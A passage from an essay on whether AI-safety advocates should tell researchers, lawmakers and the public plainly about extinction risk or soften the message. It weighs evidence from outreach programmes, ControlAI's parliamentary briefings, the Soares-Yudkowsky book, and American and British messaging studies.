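No available figures compare the later careers of people recruited by softened messages with those of people recruited by candid ones. The closest thing to a trial of candid outreach to working researchers was a series of video and phone calls that Arkose, a nonprofit, held with 311 machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average and introduced existential and catastrophic risks, then turned to research that suited the person's expertise. About half the participants gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is roughly 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call.

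Only 2.3% of the people Arkose invited responded, so those who did were unusually willing listeners. Without a softer invitation for comparison, nobody can tell whether the subject put the others off or they just ignored an email from strangers. When someone asked about later careers, Arkose said privacy made it hard to share specific successes. Arkose closed because it couldn't find funding.

More is known about people who enter through training programmes. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, has taken 446 fellows in four years and says about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. In its 2024 survey, 1.4% of alumni said they were working on making AI more capable. MATS later listed three such people, two of whom helped Anthropic with pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. In a separate count based on profiles of more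 than 600 alumni of nine programmes, an estimated 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The compiler did the count quickly and considered it only a rough guide.

Few of these recruits, then, moved openly to the other side. But they had applied to a safety programme, which makes them very different from someone who happened to attend a talk on robustness. "Works in AI safety" also covers both the most relevant research and the product testing that the 2026 critic complained about, so the 80% figure doesn't show whether people are working on the right problem.

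### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a soft pitch interests 100 people, and 10% of them go on to do work that would help prevent extinction. A candid pitch to the same audience interests only 30, but 40% of them do such work. The candid pitch then recruits 12 people who do this work, compared with 10 for the soft pitch. If the share were 30% instead of 40%, the candid pitch would recruit only 9.

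The soft pitch also leaves 90 people who are interested but do something else, and the candid pitch leaves 18. These people matter too, so the totals below count each of them as a small fraction of a person doing relevant work.

| Average effect of each of the others | Soft pitch | Candid pitch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 |
| One-twentieth as much good | 14.5 | 12.9 |
| One-twentieth as much harm | 5.5 | 11.1 |

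The pitches tie if 36 of the others do as much good as one person doing relevant work, which is a low bar for the soft pitch. Hobbhahn thought academics were worth talking to even if they never changed their research, because they review papers, influence funding and teach the next generation. The soft pitch would also do more good if three of its 90 later came to share the fear and changed their work, as long as the candid pitch gained no late converts.

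The others could do harm by setting the wrong standards for the field, or by using what they learned to make AI more capable. One commenter used invented numbers to defend training programmes against the second worry. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a programme that sends 500 to each side improves the ratio from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. That is reassuring if the ratio is what matters, but less so if the danger depends on how soon someone builds superintelligence, because the programme has also added 5% to the workforce building it.

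Nobody has measured how many people each pitch interests, how many of them do relevant work, or whether the rest help or hurt. The choice is also less stark than the table suggests, since a speaker can begin with robustness and discuss extinction later.

### Whom candour attracts

Candid messaging also selects for traits other than good judgement. Someone who hears that they will probably die may join out of despair, or may want so badly to act that they adopt a bad plan. Nanda warned that spending one's life on such risks can be depressing. He found it easier to draw motivation from intellectual satisfaction and from the company of effective altruists, who made AI safety feel "high-status". He also suspected that many people in the movement privately doubted its philosophy but deferred to what they took to be the consensus. Newcomers could likewise defer to others about the risk of extinction.

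Transformer describes a field in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving its "ideological island". People recruited by candid messaging who go straight into it would know exactly what the field is for, but might rarely hear a good argument that it is wrong.

Gates's interviews give some reason to think that a plain explanation doesn't mainly attract credulous people. Researchers who accepted the arguments for danger tended to work at higher-ranked universities than those who rejected them. But the correlation was modest and came from 67 people, and Gates had checked many other correlations without correcting for the number of comparisons.

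## What audiences do when told plainly

Gates's interviewees had a professional interest in AI, which most officials and voters don't. People who softened their messages for these wider audiences expected a blunt warning to make senators stop returning their calls and voters laugh or look away. Since 2025, campaigners have tested this by telling lawmakers plainly that AI could kill everyone, and researchers have compared the public's response to that warning with its response to milder ones. Lawmakers have taken the warning better than predicted, but it does badly at getting ordinary citizens to act.

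### British lawmakers

Alfour recalls that before ControlAI raised extinction risk with members of Parliament, many experts warned that it couldn't talk to politicians about superintelligence, extinction or binding regulation. Some recommended focusing on "current issues" instead, roughly as ControlAI had done in its deepfakes campaign. Under its new approach, staff emailed lawmakers they didn't know, briefed them in person and asked them to publicly support a statement on all three topics.

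By February 2026, after little more than a year, ControlAI had briefed over 150 lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign. Alfour also credited the campaign with two House of Lords debates that January, one on extinction risk from AI and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. He concluded that persuasion is the easiest step. Most of the lawmakers had never heard of the danger, and once they had, they cared about staying alive as much as anyone else.

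A commenter under his essay was less impressed by the list of supporters. By the commenter's count, only 35 of the 112 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The rest were in the Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. The commenter looked up five of the MPs at random and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech about superintelligence. The other four had either said nothing about AI that the commenter could find or had spoken on subjects such as deepfakes and data centres. 33 MPs had signed a parliamentary motion from the same month, and the commenter took this as a sign that a few dozen MPs dislike AI in general and will readily sign something critical of it.

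Another reader distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. He thought informing lawmakers might be enough to get "fake" actions, but that "real" ones would require persuading them of the whole argument.

Alfour answered that his aim was to show that the experts had been wrong about what politicians could bear to hear, not to write an impact report. The numbers support him on that narrower point. Up to three-quarters of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed were willing to put their names to the message that was expected to end the conversation. They weren't a random sample, since a lawmaker who agrees to a briefing about AI is probably more open to the subject than one who doesn't, and Alfour didn't say how many of ControlAI's emails went unanswered.

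ControlAI's earlier campaign, on deepfakes, allows a rough comparison with softer messaging. It won the support of 64 legislators in about six months, and the second campaign, which used the word "extinction", won 112 at a similar pace, in a little over a year. The campaigns ran at different times and with different resources, so the comparison can't show which message works better. But if the word had frightened British legislators away, the second campaign should have gone much more slowly.

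Timing also matters, because an adviser in 2018 could not have used the evidence Alfour shared most often in his briefings, the 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by company heads and leading academics. Lake's speech also relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The commenter pointed out that this was the sort of technical work that Alfour's essay treated as a distraction from warning people.

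### Officials who have never had the conversation

Lawmakers elsewhere seem to be at an earlier stage. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, sorts policymakers into four levels:

- Level 0: they know that serious people think there is a big problem.
- Level 1: they are convinced of it themselves.
- Level 2: they push for action.
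- Level 3: they push for it even when it costs them something.

He estimates that his median meeting with a senior policymaker starts below level 0. Forty current members of the US Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. He puts roughly three of them at level 3.

He acknowledges that he briefs officials for a living and thinks funders should fund more briefings. But if he is right about what officials know when those meetings start, most of them haven't been given the warning, so they haven't rejected it. Of the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 518 contained "cyber", 15 contained "superintelligence" and one contained "takeover". This count misses submissions that described the danger in other terms, but there are probably not hundreds of those.

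He also describes a case of softening that he nearly joined. Around ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for red lines on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. It referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" without naming any. The drafters hoped this would gain them access, and they worried that officials who disagreed about one named risk would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, asked the others to name the risks, and finally sent its own submission naming them. CeSIA had earlier removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake.

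He calls the joint letter a defensible bet by thoughtful people. He still thinks advocates can sometimes wait until after a first meeting to be blunt, for instance when an official could adopt a useful measure without understanding catastrophic risk.

He is also much less optimistic than Alfour about persuasion. He cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. He knows of no more effective kind of political persuasion. He expects a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff to achieve almost nothing, and thinks officials need to hear the same warning several times from people who don't work together. The two men may be describing different things, since a lawmaker who has never considered the subject can quickly agree that extinction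 would be bad and sign a statement, but still not give it any time the following week.

### Reactions to a blunt book

Soares says his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is blunt. Before it came out, they asked a wide range of people for endorsements. Soares writes in MIRI's essay on courage that they approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and the seventh said they had no time, which Soares thought might have been a polite refusal.

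Soares explained how the rest of the evidence was filtered. Famous people whom he and Yudkowsky emailed without an introduction, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, mostly didn't reply. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. People they could reach through a distant connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, responded much better. Almost everyone in that group thought the issue was at least important, and most offered a solid endorsement. Soares couldn't recall any of these approaches failing, but thought a few probably had, because the table meant to record every attempt "quickly devolved into chaos".

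Five out of seven is striking for a book with that title, but the sample is tiny. Even if the seven had been chosen at random, the true share of national security professionals who would praise the book could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 96%. The results still count against the strongest version of the case for softening, which is that a blunt warning makes serious people lose respect for the speaker.

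Some elected officials praised the book privately, but when Soares wrote his essay, before the book came out, none of the members of Congress among them would endorse it publicly. Several months after publication, a reader of Alfour's essay remarked that many important people seemed to have read the book, and that things should look very different by now if it had persuaded many of them.

Soares's dinner with an elected official supports the same conclusion. The boldest concern the other guests raised was AI helping Iranians with nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger. He feared superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map" and thought the process could start in as little as three years. The guests had been softening their views for someone who was already more worried than they sounded. People have suggested to Soares that politicians at such dinners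 are only saying what their supporters want to hear. Even so, an official who thinks supporters want to hear about extinction is unlikely to react badly when someone mentions it.

As Soares's friend pointed out when the endorsements came in, none of this shows that candour would have worked earlier. Soares advises speakers to answer dismissive listeners by asking what they know that the Nobel laureates and laboratory heads don't. That is a good reply now, but before 2023 few laureates or laboratory heads had said anything a speaker could cite.

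The speaker's manner also affects the response. Soares thinks that if a speaker seems ashamed of a belief, listeners learn to treat it as shameful. A commenter agreed that speakers should be confident, but warned against acting as if a contentious claim were obvious, because listeners then wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots. He had done this in a talk, and someone wrote a blog post criticising him. He recommended stating one's concerns plainly while signalling which parts are harder to accept. He finds it easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take their stuff.

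### What Americans said would move them

The best evidence for near-term framing comes from research on the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. The other two are from Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

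The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. A person saw each message three or four times on average, which let the researchers put all 18 on one scale. Jobs ranked highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Inequality, mental health and existential risk were more often picked as least compelling, and existential risk came last overall.

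Existential risk was the worst or second-worst performing theme in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract slightly overstates this by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the lowest-ranked one works. Someone who would sign a petition about any of the six themes still has to call one of the messages the least compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme", but their test shows only that it is less effective than the alternatives. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own prospects to political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. So even the winning theme might produce fewer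 letters to Congress than its score suggests.

With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can also greatly lower a theme's average. The mental health theme did poorly largely because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Three different sentences about extinction might have scored better or worse.

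The paper offers three psychological explanations for the low score. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they are extending these ideas from other fields and have no direct experiments on AI. They also consider a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion even though a full nuclear war had never happened. They reply that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions still remembered bombed cities. If that's right, people can respond to the prospect of mass death when they can picture it, so fear of death can't be the whole explanation.

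### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a larger test in March 2026 to learn which of AI's harms move people from concern to action. According to the group's own account in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), it registered its plan in advance and randomly assigned 11 arguments about AI's harms among 3,467 British adults. It also gave participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed it.

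Environmental harm scored highest on the trial's index of willingness to act, at 100. Job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest. The index is a relative measure, so extinction's score doesn't mean that one-seventh as many people signed the petition. Willingness to act was associated with anger, but not with fear or anxiety. This puts extinction messages at a disadvantage, because they frighten people more easily than they give them someone to be angry with.

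The group's background is relevant to how it interprets the results. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations, says that its founder worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion and lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders. After discussing the trial, the article in Waging Nonviolence asks donors to support campaigns against data centres, which have received more than a third of that fund's 2026 grants. This doesn't make the result wrong, and random assignment and advance registration make it harder to produce a convenient answer. The proposal also notes that messages that work in an experiment may not get people to turn out in real life, a weakness of any such trial.

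Events so far have been consistent with this. A London march in February 2026, the biggest that the campaign group PauseAI had ever held, drew about 300 people. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office the next month drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. By contrast, Seattle's council received more than 96,000 emails before the city adopted a moratorium on data centres. These comparisons favour local issues, because a council can quickly refuse planning permission for a data centre and nobody can do the same for superintelligence. But that difference is also part of the explanation, since people act more readily when they can see what their action would achieve.

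Jobs came top in the American survey but well below the environment in the British trial. The American survey had no environmental theme, so jobs faced weaker competition. It also asked people to compare short messages, while the trial had people read about a harm and then measured what they were willing to do. People may not be willing to march about the worry they mention first. Extinction came last in both studies, despite their different countries and methods.

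Both studies also predate Coxon's resignation post of September 2026. Public reactions to extinction may have changed since then, and neither study can show whether people who read the post did anything afterwards.

### Why an average can mislead

A message can be the least effective on average and still have a large effect on a few people. Trippenbach and colleagues say that "early warnings of mortal danger" moved them to act, but they consider people like themselves unusual. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that he "didn't know anything about AI" until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, which predicts that everyone on Earth will die. He then changed careers. A survey that ranks themes by average appeal gives little weight to people like him, but a small movement may depend on them.

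Strong reactions can also be dangerous. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk from AI. PauseAI, whose online forum he had reportedly used, condemned the attack and all violence. One case is not enough to estimate how often plain warnings lead to violence. Transformer notes that decades of climate activism, much of it about the survival of civilisation, have produced less violence than one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

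Short messages about extinction may also do badly because they leave out how it would happen. In Social Change Lab's trial, reading about AI-enabled warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. One policy advocate guessed that people need to see the mechanism before they worry about the outcome, which is close to what Hobbhahn learned from academics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports a study in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was invented, while the others came from real news reports, so people evidently don't need a danger to have happened already and may just need to imagine it happening to somebody.

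If so, a speaker can stay candid without changing the subject by describing how a system might escape its makers' control and what would then happen to one town. This takes longer than a sentence on a survey form. ControlAI had time for it with lawmakers, but the pollsters didn't with the public.

### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments tested the view, held by critics such as Kayser-Bril, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

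This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed supply of worry. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of a parliament, which has limited time to debate AI, or of a politician looking for a reason to delay a costly rule. It also shows that extinction messages raise concern, so their poor results in the other two studies can't mean that people ignore them.

Figures on how many people worry about losing control of AI are less reliable than they look. A 2026 forum post credited the Seismic Foundation with finding that such concern had almost halved in two years, from 67% to 36%, while warnings about extinction multiplied. That would weaken the case for candour. But Trippenbach and Scala, who work at the foundation, describe concern as "holding steady" at around 60%, citing the foundation's 2025 survey and a 2023 British government survey.

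The foundation surveyed five countries in June 2025. A single survey can't measure a change over two years, so the fall must come from a comparison with some earlier poll, and differences in the question or the countries could easily explain a gap of that size. The steady 60% also combines different polls, but at least it comes from people who know the foundation's data. The safest reading is that three years of warnings neither raised public concern much nor destroyed it. In a 2026 American survey, 77% of people thought that AI was already behaving in ways its developers didn't intend or was likely to, but people can expect this without worrying about it.

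### Agreement, concern and action

The evidence from lawmakers and the public is compatible because it concerns different outcomes. ControlAI asked individual lawmakers to agree with a statement after a conversation, while Hoes and Gilardi measured how worried people were. The American survey and the British trial were about getting citizens to act, and the trial found that this differs from worrying them. People mentioned job loss most often without prompting and were most willing to act on environmental harm, but AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026). *Monthly contestation updates* inferred from this concern that warfare was the subject most likely to start a protest movement, but the trial's results contradict that inference.

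The head of CeSIA similarly distinguishes between convincing decision-makers and making it politically damaging for them to do nothing. An adviser who has half an hour with a minister needs the minister to understand the danger, while a movement that wants a council to receive 10,000 emails needs each sender to care enough to write one, and their reasons can differ.

Success with politicians may depend on success with their constituents. The members of Congress who liked Soares and Yudkowsky's book but wouldn't endorse it had apparently received the message but had no reason to take a risk for it. Angry constituents could give them one. But if those constituents are angry about water bills, they will reward a politician for fixing water bills, and a politician who has never heard the graver argument about AI won't know that other problems need fixing.

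The case for softening the message is now weak for people who brief officials, but considerably stronger for people who organise the public, at least as a guide to which subject they should raise first. The findings about the public don't justify withholding the risk of extinction from an official who has asked what could go wrong.

### Near-term harms as an entry point

Campaigners who fear extinction but talk about jobs or children sometimes defend this openly. Sherman told Transformer that existential risk is his main concern, but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that jobs, surveillance and data centres are what people are feeling now, but that this doesn't mean "they don't believe in Skynet".

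A technology founder who had recently turned to AI safety gave a fuller version of this defence in 2026. He suggested that a parent who first worries about chatbots that pose as friends may come to understand why nobody can make these systems completely safe for children, and then begin to see what the same problem would mean elsewhere. He also thought ControlAI's candour with parliamentarians was critical work, so he was recommending different starting points for different audiences.

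His main precedent is the case of Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after Instagram's algorithm had shown her harmful content. Her father's campaign and a coroner's findings turned attention from individual posts to platform design, and the Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than the harm that prompted it. The case is a fair example of a narrow concern producing a broad law, but it's a poor precedent for concealing an aim, because her father was campaigning about exactly what he cared about and the law broadened in the direction his campaign had already taken.

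Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a similar spillover from public anger about suicides linked to chatbots. That anger could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that the response could stop at age limits and parental controls, and say campaigners will have to deliberately connect these harms to catastrophic risks. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a movement about everyone's concerns will drop extinction altogether. His worry gained some support in 2026, when the G7, the group of large rich democracies, made child safety its main AI priority and left loss of control out of its ministerial declaration.

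A dispute in Uruguay shows how a campaign's aims can differ from those of some of its members. Google planned a data centre there that would have used two million gallons of drinking water a day during a severe shortage. After residents objected, it agreed to build a smaller one that didn't use water for cooling, and the project went ahead. This gave residents who cared about water most of what they wanted, but a campaigner who had joined them to slow down AI would have gained very little. That campaigner would then have had to choose between giving up, inventing more objections about water, and telling the residents their real concern.

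Inventing objections would be deception by almost any standard. If a campaigner stops short of that, the test of their honesty is whether they would have backed the same cause if extinction were impossible. The same test applied to ControlAI's deepfakes campaign.

The entry-point defence also depends on the group later telling its supporters about its larger worry, which other people can check. If a group has run a children's safety campaign for three years and its supporters have never heard it mention losing control of AI, it hasn't done this. The group could explain that worry on its website or bring it up at the second meeting.

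Researchers have mostly compared messages about extinction with messages about other subjects, so they know little about how mentioning extinction alongside a nearer worry would affect people's willingness to act. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning extinction wouldn't make the parents care less about the chatbots. Some parents might still find the group strange and leave, but those who stayed would know what kind of campaign they had joined.
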